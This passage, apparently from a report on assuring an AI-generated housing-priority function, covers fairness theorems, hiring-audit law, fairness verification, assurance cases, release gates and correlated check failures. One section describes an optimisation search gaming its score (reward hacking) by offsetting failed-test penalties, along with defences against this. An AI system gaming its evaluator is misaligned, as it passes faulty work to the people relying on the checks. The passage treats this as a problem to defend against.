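If the need rate p differs between two groups, a yes-or-no rule with the same predictive value in both can't also have the same true-positive and false-positive rates in both. An exception is a rule that never gives aid to a family that doesn't need it, because its false-positive rate is zero in both groups.

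Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. Because 51% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally likely to be right for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

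Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that return a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 70%, 70% are in need, and likewise for every other score.
2. Balance for the positive class: people in need have the same average score in both groups.
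3. Balance for the negative class: people not in need have the same average score in both groups.

A program can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal need rates or the available information determines exactly who is in need. It can come close only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem applies to any method of assigning the scores, including human judgement, so giving the decision back to the city's officers wouldn't avoid it. The housing function's priority is not a probability of need, so calibration has no direct meaning for it, but Chouldechova's result applies once the city uses a cutoff.

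Neither theorem justifies a large gap, because a more accurate function can shrink the conflict, though not remove it. With a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the predictive values in the example become 95% and about 83%, so the gap falls from 30 percentage points to about 12. The theorems also allow some measures to be equal across groups at the same time. The version of the example with a 5% false-positive rate in group B has equal predictive values and equal true-positive rates.

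The right measure depends on how the decision affects people. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and university places, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. She also shows how to translate a gap in error rates into consequences by multiplying it by the size of the penalty or benefit. If aid is worth $500 a month and reaches 80% of the families in need in one group but 60% in another, families in need in the second group receive $100 a month less on average. For housing aid, this gap in true-positive rates is probably the most important one, because the aid exists for families in need. The council should choose the measure before anyone sees the results, so that the city can't report whichever one looks best.

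### The four-fifths rule

US employers often test selection rates with the four-fifths rule, which counts a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination.

Suppose that the city gives aid to 30% of one group and 21% of another. The ratio is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70, which is below 0.80. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on the number of applicants. With 100 in each group, the overall selection rate is 25.5%, and the usual test statistic is

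z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.5.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when there is no real difference. A z of 1.5 is therefore not significant. With the same two selection rates but 1,000 applicants in each group, z is about 4.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a million.

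A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the function treats the groups equally. With 100 applicants per group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.43 to 1.14, so the data are compatible with either a severe disparity or none. With 1,000 per group, it runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. The city could then be confident that a real gap exists, but not quite confident that the true ratio is below 0.80.

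In very large samples, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the rates are 30% and 29% with 100,000 applicants in each group, z is about 4.9 although the ratio is 0.97. The city should therefore report the rates, the ratio and the confidence interval together.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 95% of one group and 90% of another get aid, the ratio is 0.95 and the function passes easily, even though the second group's refusal rate is twice the first's (10% against 5%).

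### Proofs about group rates

Some tools prove statements about selection rates instead of estimating the rates from records. They need a population model, a short program that describes how people's characteristics vary and relate to group membership.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool of this kind called FairSquare. In one example, a program decides whom to hire from each applicant's college ranking and years of experience, without reading their ethnicity. In the population model, minority applicants attend colleges ranked five places lower on average. FairSquare tries to prove that their hiring rate is more than 90% of everyone else's.

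1. FairSquare translates the population model and the hiring program into formulas. Together, these describe a region containing every kind of applicant the program would hire.
2. An SMT solver finds boxes that fit inside the region. The probability that an applicant falls inside a box is easy to calculate from the population model.
3. Adding more boxes raises the lower bound on the hiring rate. FairSquare finds an upper bound too, and uses both to bound the ratio between the groups.
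4. It stops when the bounds settle the question.

Here the upper bound on the ratio fell below 0.9, proving that the program lacks the property. When the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, the lower bound rose above 0.9, proving that the new version has it.

Both verdicts depend on the assumption about colleges. If both groups had the same distribution of college rankings in the model, their hiring rates would be identical and the original program would pass.

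FairSquare is slow on large programs. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VeriFair, which runs the program on people drawn at random from the population model until it can answer with a chosen probability of error. VeriFair checked a neural network with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with an error probability of one in ten billion. The largest network in FairSquare's test collection had 37 parameters. VeriFair may never finish if the true ratio lies exactly on the threshold.

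The one-in-ten-billion figure covers only errors from random sampling. If the population model is wrong, VeriFair can give the wrong answer about real applicants no matter how many samples it draws from that model.

Fairify, a tool for neural networks, checks a different property. It tries to prove that a network would pass the attribute-change test on every allowed input, so it needs no population model. A network with the northern postcode rule could still pass the test.

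*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a population model, perhaps based on census data, for every organisation to use. This would stop organisations from choosing a model that makes their program look fair. But people who apply for housing aid are not representative of the census population, so the city would still need a model of its own applicants. The city can check outcomes for last year's applicants without a proof, by running the function on each of them. A proof could help with questions about a future population, if the city can describe that population well enough.

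### Problems with the data

Error rates and predictive values are only as accurate as the record of who was in need. The city's records contain its officers' decisions, which may be wrong in the same way as the function's. Suppose 100 families in the south are in need but the officers recognised only 60 of them. The function gives aid to 48 of those 60 and to none of the other 40. An audit based on the officers' decisions would report a true-positive rate of 80%, when the real rate is 48%. If the function also gave aid to 80% of families in need in the north, where the officers had recognised them all, the audit would find no disparity in true-positive rates.

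Reoffending data can have a similar fault. Kleinberg and colleagues describe risk tools that predict future arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Better labels usually require new work. The city could have had trained assessors visit a random sample of applicants, including some with low priority, without telling the assessors what the function had recommended. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it needs no labels, but it can't show whether the aid reached the right families.

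Missing protected attributes make even selection rates uncertain. Gerchick and colleagues calculate bounds for this. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x other applicants have no recorded group, then in the extreme case where all x belong to this group, its selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

For example, suppose 27 of 100 known minority applicants get aid, compared with 30% of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio is 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, the minority rate could be anywhere from 18% to about 51%, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.71. Those extremes assume that all 50 belong to the minority group, which is unlikely, but the range shows how much leaving these applicants out could affect the reported ratio.

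In a small group, an audit can detect only very large gaps. If 30% of a group of 20 people get aid, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Combining small groups reduces this error but can hide a disparity. Suppose four groups have 100 people each, and aid goes to 30 minority women, 70 minority men, 70 other women and 30 other men. Women and men then get aid at the same rate, 50%, and so do minority applicants and everyone else. Only a comparison of all four groups shows that minority women get aid less than half as often as minority men.

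Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about 64%. A surprising gap in a small group is therefore a reason to collect more cases, and to combine several years of applications if the rules did not change.

An audit can also go out of date even if the code doesn't change. Suppose priority scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the minority average is 5.5 points lower. Minority applicants make up a fifth of the pool. If the city can help the top half of applicants, the ratio of the minority selection rate to the majority rate is about 0.61. If a budget cut leaves money for only the top 6%, the ratio falls to about 0.31, because the same gap in averages has a larger effect on the ratio when the cutoff is higher. The city should repeat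 the audit whenever the cutoff or the mix of applicants changes, which is one reason to monitor a program after release.

### What New York City's hiring audits showed

New York City has required outcome audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. Each year, an independent auditor must compare the tool's results by sex, by race and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. The law does not require the tool to pass the four-fifths rule or any other threshold.

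For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices from only 13. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. A company that gives a tool's score more weight than any other factor has to audit the tool, while another company using the same tool may not. An employer might also have had an audit done and withheld a bad result. The paper uses the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

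Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection or scoring rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. The 53% figure is compatible with the earlier study's finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

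The published figures had serious weaknesses:

- In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where the reports gave the number missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case. If the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure was 28%.
- The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many reports gave no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.
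- Employers may rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. A reader often couldn't tell whether an audit included any of the employer's own applicants.
- About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records from real hiring. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with Python's random number function, and such scores reveal nothing about the tool.

For tools that score applicants, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. In the bell-curve example, it would give a ratio of about 0.61 both before and after the budget cut, although the ratio among people who get aid halved. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the auditor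 should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, including the people who use its scores.

Some of these problems seem to arise because this kind of audit is new. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, built software to produce the audits and had difficulties with data quality, group coverage and the impact ratios themselves. Weak enforcement also contributed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told businesses to expect the department to be more aggressive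 in general, though this may not extend to hiring audits.

The city's experience is good evidence that requiring employers to publish ratios is not enough. It is much weaker evidence about whether the law reduced discrimination, because nobody has comparable figures from the employers that published nothing.

### Duties in the European Union and Colorado

As of early December 2026, the main duties for high-risk decisions under the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law have not yet taken effect.

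The AI Act's high-risk list includes both hiring tools and the systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It could cover a European city's housing function, though lawyers would have to decide whether a short program produced by a search counts as an AI system. The duties for high-risk systems include examining training data for bias, keeping records and allowing human oversight. The Act sets no numerical limit on differences between groups.

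The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, amended the Act and postponed these duties. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for the high-risk list apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but by October only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was ready.

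European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, and groups are difficult to compare when these protected attributes are missing. The amendment also loosens this restriction. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that more organisations may now process such data to detect bias, including those whose systems are not high-risk, but only when strictly necessary. The provision does not require organisations to look for bias.

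Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes it as narrower than the old one. The state's draft rules from October include meaningful human review of automated decisions. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they take effect. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on egregious and intentional violations while organisations adjust. Crenshaw points out that this statement is not binding, so an organisation that uses a machine-generated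 algorithm in Colorado can't count on a grace period.

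## Deciding whether to deploy

The methods in the earlier sections support different claims about a program, and none supports them all. The table compares the methods for the housing function.

| Method | Claim it supports | Assumptions | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | The function agrees with officers at about the measured rate | The cases resemble future applicants, and nobody used them to choose the function | The function copies the officers' neglect of a district |
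| Security scan | The code contains no pattern that the scanner's rules class as dangerous | The rules cover the relevant flaws | Any member of staff can open any application |
| Sound static analysis | No allowed input causes a particular type of error, such as an overflow | The analyser models the language, libraries and input range correctly | The function ignores household size |
| Code review | A reviewer looked for certain faults and found none | The reviewer knows the policy and reads closely | The waiting-time counter returns to zero after 255 |
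| Sandbox | The program can't reach files or networks outside its limits | The settings are in force and the isolation software works | An officer acts on a wrong priority |
| Property-based or metamorphic test | A stated property held on every input tried | The property is right and the generator includes unusual applicants | A branch runs only for one income and one waiting time |
| *n* random tests without a failure | The failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence | The tests are independent draws from real use, and the oracle is right | One applicant in 5,000 gets a wrong priority, if *n* is 1,000 |
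| Formal proof | The code meets its specification on every allowed input | The specification is right and the trusted base works | The web form passes days instead of months |
| Attribute-change test | Changing only an applicant's sex or race changed no priority | The tests cover the relevant combinations of inputs | A postcode rule acts as a proxy for race |
| Outcome audit | Selection rates differ between groups by the measured amount, within a margin of error | Group data are complete, and the cases and cutoff match real use | Each group gets an equal share of aid, but the wrong families get it |

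The city can't combine these results into one grade, because a success in one row doesn't make up for a failure in another. A proof about waiting time doesn't help a family that loses its place because of its postcode. The city needs to state which claim each result supports and what would undermine that claim.

### An assurance case for the housing function

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use, made up of a hierarchy of claims that rest on evidence. Engineers use them widely in aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). The top claim should be narrow, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that it name the versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority and how much risk is acceptable.

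A good case also lists its defeaters, which *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) defines as reasons that challenge a claim. In eliminative argumentation, the writers build the case by looking for defeaters and ruling them out one at a time.

For the city, the top claim might be that version 4 of the function may rank this year's applicants, on the city's own server, as long as officers can overrule any priority. Five smaller claims would support it:

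1. A longer wait never lowers anyone's priority. *Evidence:* a proof, and a metamorphic test of the deployed Python code. *Defeater:* the web form passes the wrong unit.
2. The function can't leak applicants' details. *Evidence:* a sandbox whose limits an engineer has tried to break. *Defeater:* the live server uses different settings.
3. Invalid applications reach an officer. *Evidence:* fuzzing of the code that reads the forms. *Defeater:* the officers have no time to deal with them.
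4. Any gap between groups has a reason that the council accepts. *Evidence:* an outcome audit on last year's applicants. *Defeater:* the gap comes from a rule that nobody can justify.
5. The priorities reflect need as the council defines it. *Evidence:* visits by trained assessors to a random sample of applicants. *Defeater:* the assessors find families in serious need with low priorities.

Suppose version 4 is the function with the northern postcode rule, which lowers minority applicants' scores by 5.5 points on average. Unless the council has a good reason for the rule, claim 4 fails and so does the top claim, however strong the proof for claim 1. If engineers remove the rule, they create version 5, and the city has to check which old results still apply to it.

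The case should also record what kind of evidence supports each claim. PDD Kit, the planning tool from GitHub Next, labels every result by how it was verified, so a reader can tell a proof from a test. An assurance case can still mislead if its writers want the program released and leave out an awkward defeater, so someone with no stake in the release should try to add to the list of defeaters.

### Why release needs its own pass-or-fail check

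A search already checks each candidate, so it may seem wasteful to check the winner again. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the checking into three stages:

1. Validation examines the code without running its main logic, looking for syntax errors and security violations. If the code fails, the evaluation stops and returns a huge penalty, such as −10¹².
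2. Verification runs the code in isolation on functional tests. It returns the share of tests passed instead of a simple pass or fail.
3. Evaluation measures performance, such as speed, memory use or forecast accuracy.

The evaluator then combines the results into the single score that the search maximises.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises users to treat even hard constraints as graded penalties. If every faulty candidate got the same score, the search couldn't favor candidates that are closer to working. A candidate that passes four tests out of five should get partial credit, because one more change might fix it.

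The disadvantage of penalizing failed tests is that a candidate can offset the penalty by scoring well elsewhere. Suppose one housing function agrees with the officers on 81% of cases and passes every test of the waiting rule, while another agrees on 84% but fails 2% of those tests. If the score is the percentage agreement minus the percentage of failed tests, the functions score 81 and 82, so the faulty one wins. Doubling the penalty lowers its score to 80, but a third function with the same fault and 86% agreement would then win with 82.

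Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that a search may ignore a penalty in this way and recommends raising its weight substantially. To rule out the trade, the penalty for one failed test must exceed the whole range of agreement scores, here 100 points. A function with one failure would still score higher than one with twenty, so the score would still guide the search towards fewer failures. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* goes further and recommends making correctness a hard gate instead of part of the score, and calls this the primary defence against gaming.

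The conflicting advice makes sense if users apply it at different stages. Graded penalties help a search find good candidates, but a release decision needs conditions that a candidate must meet however well it does on other measures. If every candidate breaks a rule, a search still returns the highest scorer, while a release check can reject them all.

The workflow in Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* ends with retrieving the best candidate and implementing it directly, without a separate release check. Some customers clearly add their own. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a director at the software company JetBrains, who says that engineers still own the benchmark, the review and the release decision.

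The city's release check should use tests that were not used in the search, and each condition needs an exact threshold. For example, the city could replace "no large gap between groups" with a requirement that the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of selection rates lie above 0.80. The council should set these thresholds in advance, along with the fairness measure.

### Why checks do not simply multiply

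Suppose tests miss 10% of faults and a code review also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both checks. If both miss the same faults, 10% get past and the second check adds nothing.

Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If each check misses a share m of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m).

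With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%.

Even unrelated checks can tend to miss the same faults if some faults are hard for both to find. If a fifth of all faults are hard, and each check misses half of those but catches everything else, then each check misses 10% of all faults. A quarter of the hard faults get past both checks, which is 5% of all faults. Multiplying the two miss rates would predict 1%.

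In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents. They collected 48 programs that had each passed 200 acceptance tests and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

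A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures in the million inputs from 387 to 131. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been less than one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%. Varying the model helped much more than varying the programming language or the prompt.

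Reviews also overlap in the errors they catch. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so some of the gain may come from ability rather than independence. Song excluded one run whose records might not have been genuine model output and could not fully verify the other same-model records.

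Having a different model review the code doesn't help if it lacks the same knowledge as the model that wrote it. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026), four models each reviewed a function five times, and none noticed that it broke a medical coding rule against listing the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis. A test written from the rule caught the fault, though Zietsman knew where it was when preparing the test. Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

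The worst arrangement is for one model to write the code, the tests and the review, because it can repeat the same misreading of the request in all three. Konstantinou and colleagues also found that models write weaker tests after seeing faulty code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code revealed the bug.

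The city can estimate the overlap by planting faults in copies of the function and counting how many both checks in each pair miss. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the true overlap could be larger. The city should also write down what its checks have in common. A proof and a property-based test may use different software, but if they use the same specification, neither will find faults that the specification doesn't cover.

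### Release in stages

A program that passes its release check can still encounter conditions that nobody anticipated. Engineers limit the damage by increasing its influence in stages and making sure they can roll it back.

In the first stage, often called shadow running, the new function ranks real applications alongside the old system, but nobody acts on its results. Engineers examine the applications whose positions differ most between the two rankings. They could find, for example, that the web form passes days instead of months. Shadow running can't show how officers or applicants would respond to the new priorities, because they never see them.

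The function then handles a small share of cases. A ranked queue needs some care because a priority of 60 from the new function may not mean the same as 60 from the old one. The city could pick 5% of applicants at random, rank them separately and reserve 5% of the budget for them. With 50,000 applicants, the pilot would include 2,500 people, and a fault that affects one applicant in 5,000 would have only about a 39% chance of appearing. A pilot that finds no faults is therefore weak evidence that there are no rare ones.

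Before the pilot, the city should set conditions that trigger a return to the old system, such as a priority outside 0 to 100, a ranking that takes more than ten minutes, or a sharp rise in applications sent to officers. Software can also check the waiting rule on live cases. For each applicant, it can compute the priority for every shorter wait and stop the ranking if any result is higher than the applicant's actual priority. That takes at most 1,200 extra calculations per applicant, or about a minute for all 50,000 at a million calculations a second.

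Restoring the old code doesn't undo decisions the city has already made. The city therefore needs a record of each applicant's inputs, the priority assigned and the version of the function that assigned it, so it can find and reconsider every application the fault affected. If the fallback is a manual process, officers also have to keep practising it.

Any change to the code, the data or the use of the program can invalidate earlier evidence. A new rule in the function requires a new proof, and a smaller budget requires a new outcome audit. A neighbouring city that wants to use the function has to check whether its policy, forms and applicants are similar enough for the existing evidence to apply. The assurance case should list in advance the changes that require new checks.

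### The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

The best-known deployed program from AlphaEvolve is a seven-line rule that helps Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, choose a machine for each job. Google's engineers first scored candidate rules in a simulator, using historical snapshots of jobs and machines. They then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not seen, released it across all the data centres, and measured the effect. According to Novikov and colleagues, by May 2025 the rule had been in production for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

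The scheduler's design also limits the harm the rule can do. Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run a job, and the rule only ranks those. A poor ranking can waste capacity, but it can't place a job on a machine that is too small.

The public accounts leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge the release. They don't describe a pilot, the limits that would have triggered a rollback, how often Google rechecks the rule as its workloads change, or how the scheduler avoids dividing by zero if a job requests no memory. Google may well have dealt with all of this privately. The 0.7% figure is good evidence that the rule works on average, but it is little evidence about rare failures.

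Google has published more about another change to Borg, a method that predicts how long virtual machines will run so that Borg can group them better. *LAVA* (2024) reports that the first two waves of pilots compared the new method with the old one in three pools of machines. The share of empty machines, which Google wanted to increase, rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points, so a single pilot could have given a misleading estimate of the benefit.

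Engineers also monitored memory use, the time each scheduling pass took and how often the new method decided the outcome. In an early deployment, this monitoring exposed a bug in how the scheduler called the prediction model. The model's accuracy held up for several months, but the model needed retraining about once a month to keep accuracy high, partly because new kinds of workload arrived. This shows that Google can release a change to Borg carefully, but not that the AlphaEvolve rule went through the same steps.

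### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

The amount of evidence needed before deployment should depend on how bad a failure could be, how many people it could affect, whether anyone would notice and whether the organisation could fix it. A bad warehouse route wastes a few minutes, and the worker who walks it will probably complain, so a test on held-out data, a sandbox trial and an easy way back to the old routes may be enough. An algorithm that sets housing priority needs more evidence, because an error can leave a family without aid for months and the family may never learn why.

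Google was stricter about a change to one of its chips than about a scheduling rule. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and the new circuit had to pass verification that it still worked correctly before it went into the design. This caution makes sense because engineers can withdraw a scheduling rule in software but can't easily repair a circuit in chips already made.

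The city can work out how much evidence it needs from how much harm it is willing to risk. If it ranks 50,000 applicants a year and would accept at most five seriously wrong priorities, the failure rate can be at most 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this through random testing would take 30,000 realistic cases without a failure, each with a reliable verdict. The city doesn't have that many verdicts. It could instead prove that the function has the most important properties, or limit what it can decide alone, for example by having an officer review every refusal.

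An organisation should not deploy a program if any of these is true:

- The people responsible haven't agreed on what it should do.
- It fails a required condition, or the assurance case has a serious defeater that nobody has answered.
- One failure could cause severe, irreversible harm, and neither a proof nor an independent safeguard makes such a failure unlikely enough.
- Nobody would notice its failures, or there is no working fallback.
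- The people it affects have no way to challenge a wrong decision.

Keeping the old system can also do harm: if the city's officers neglect the south, every month of delay leaves families there at a disadvantage. The city should therefore audit its current process in the same way as the new function, and compare both with a simple formula the council could write itself. If that formula identifies families in need nearly as well as the new function, the city should probably use the formula, because it has fewer lines to check and the council can explain every line.
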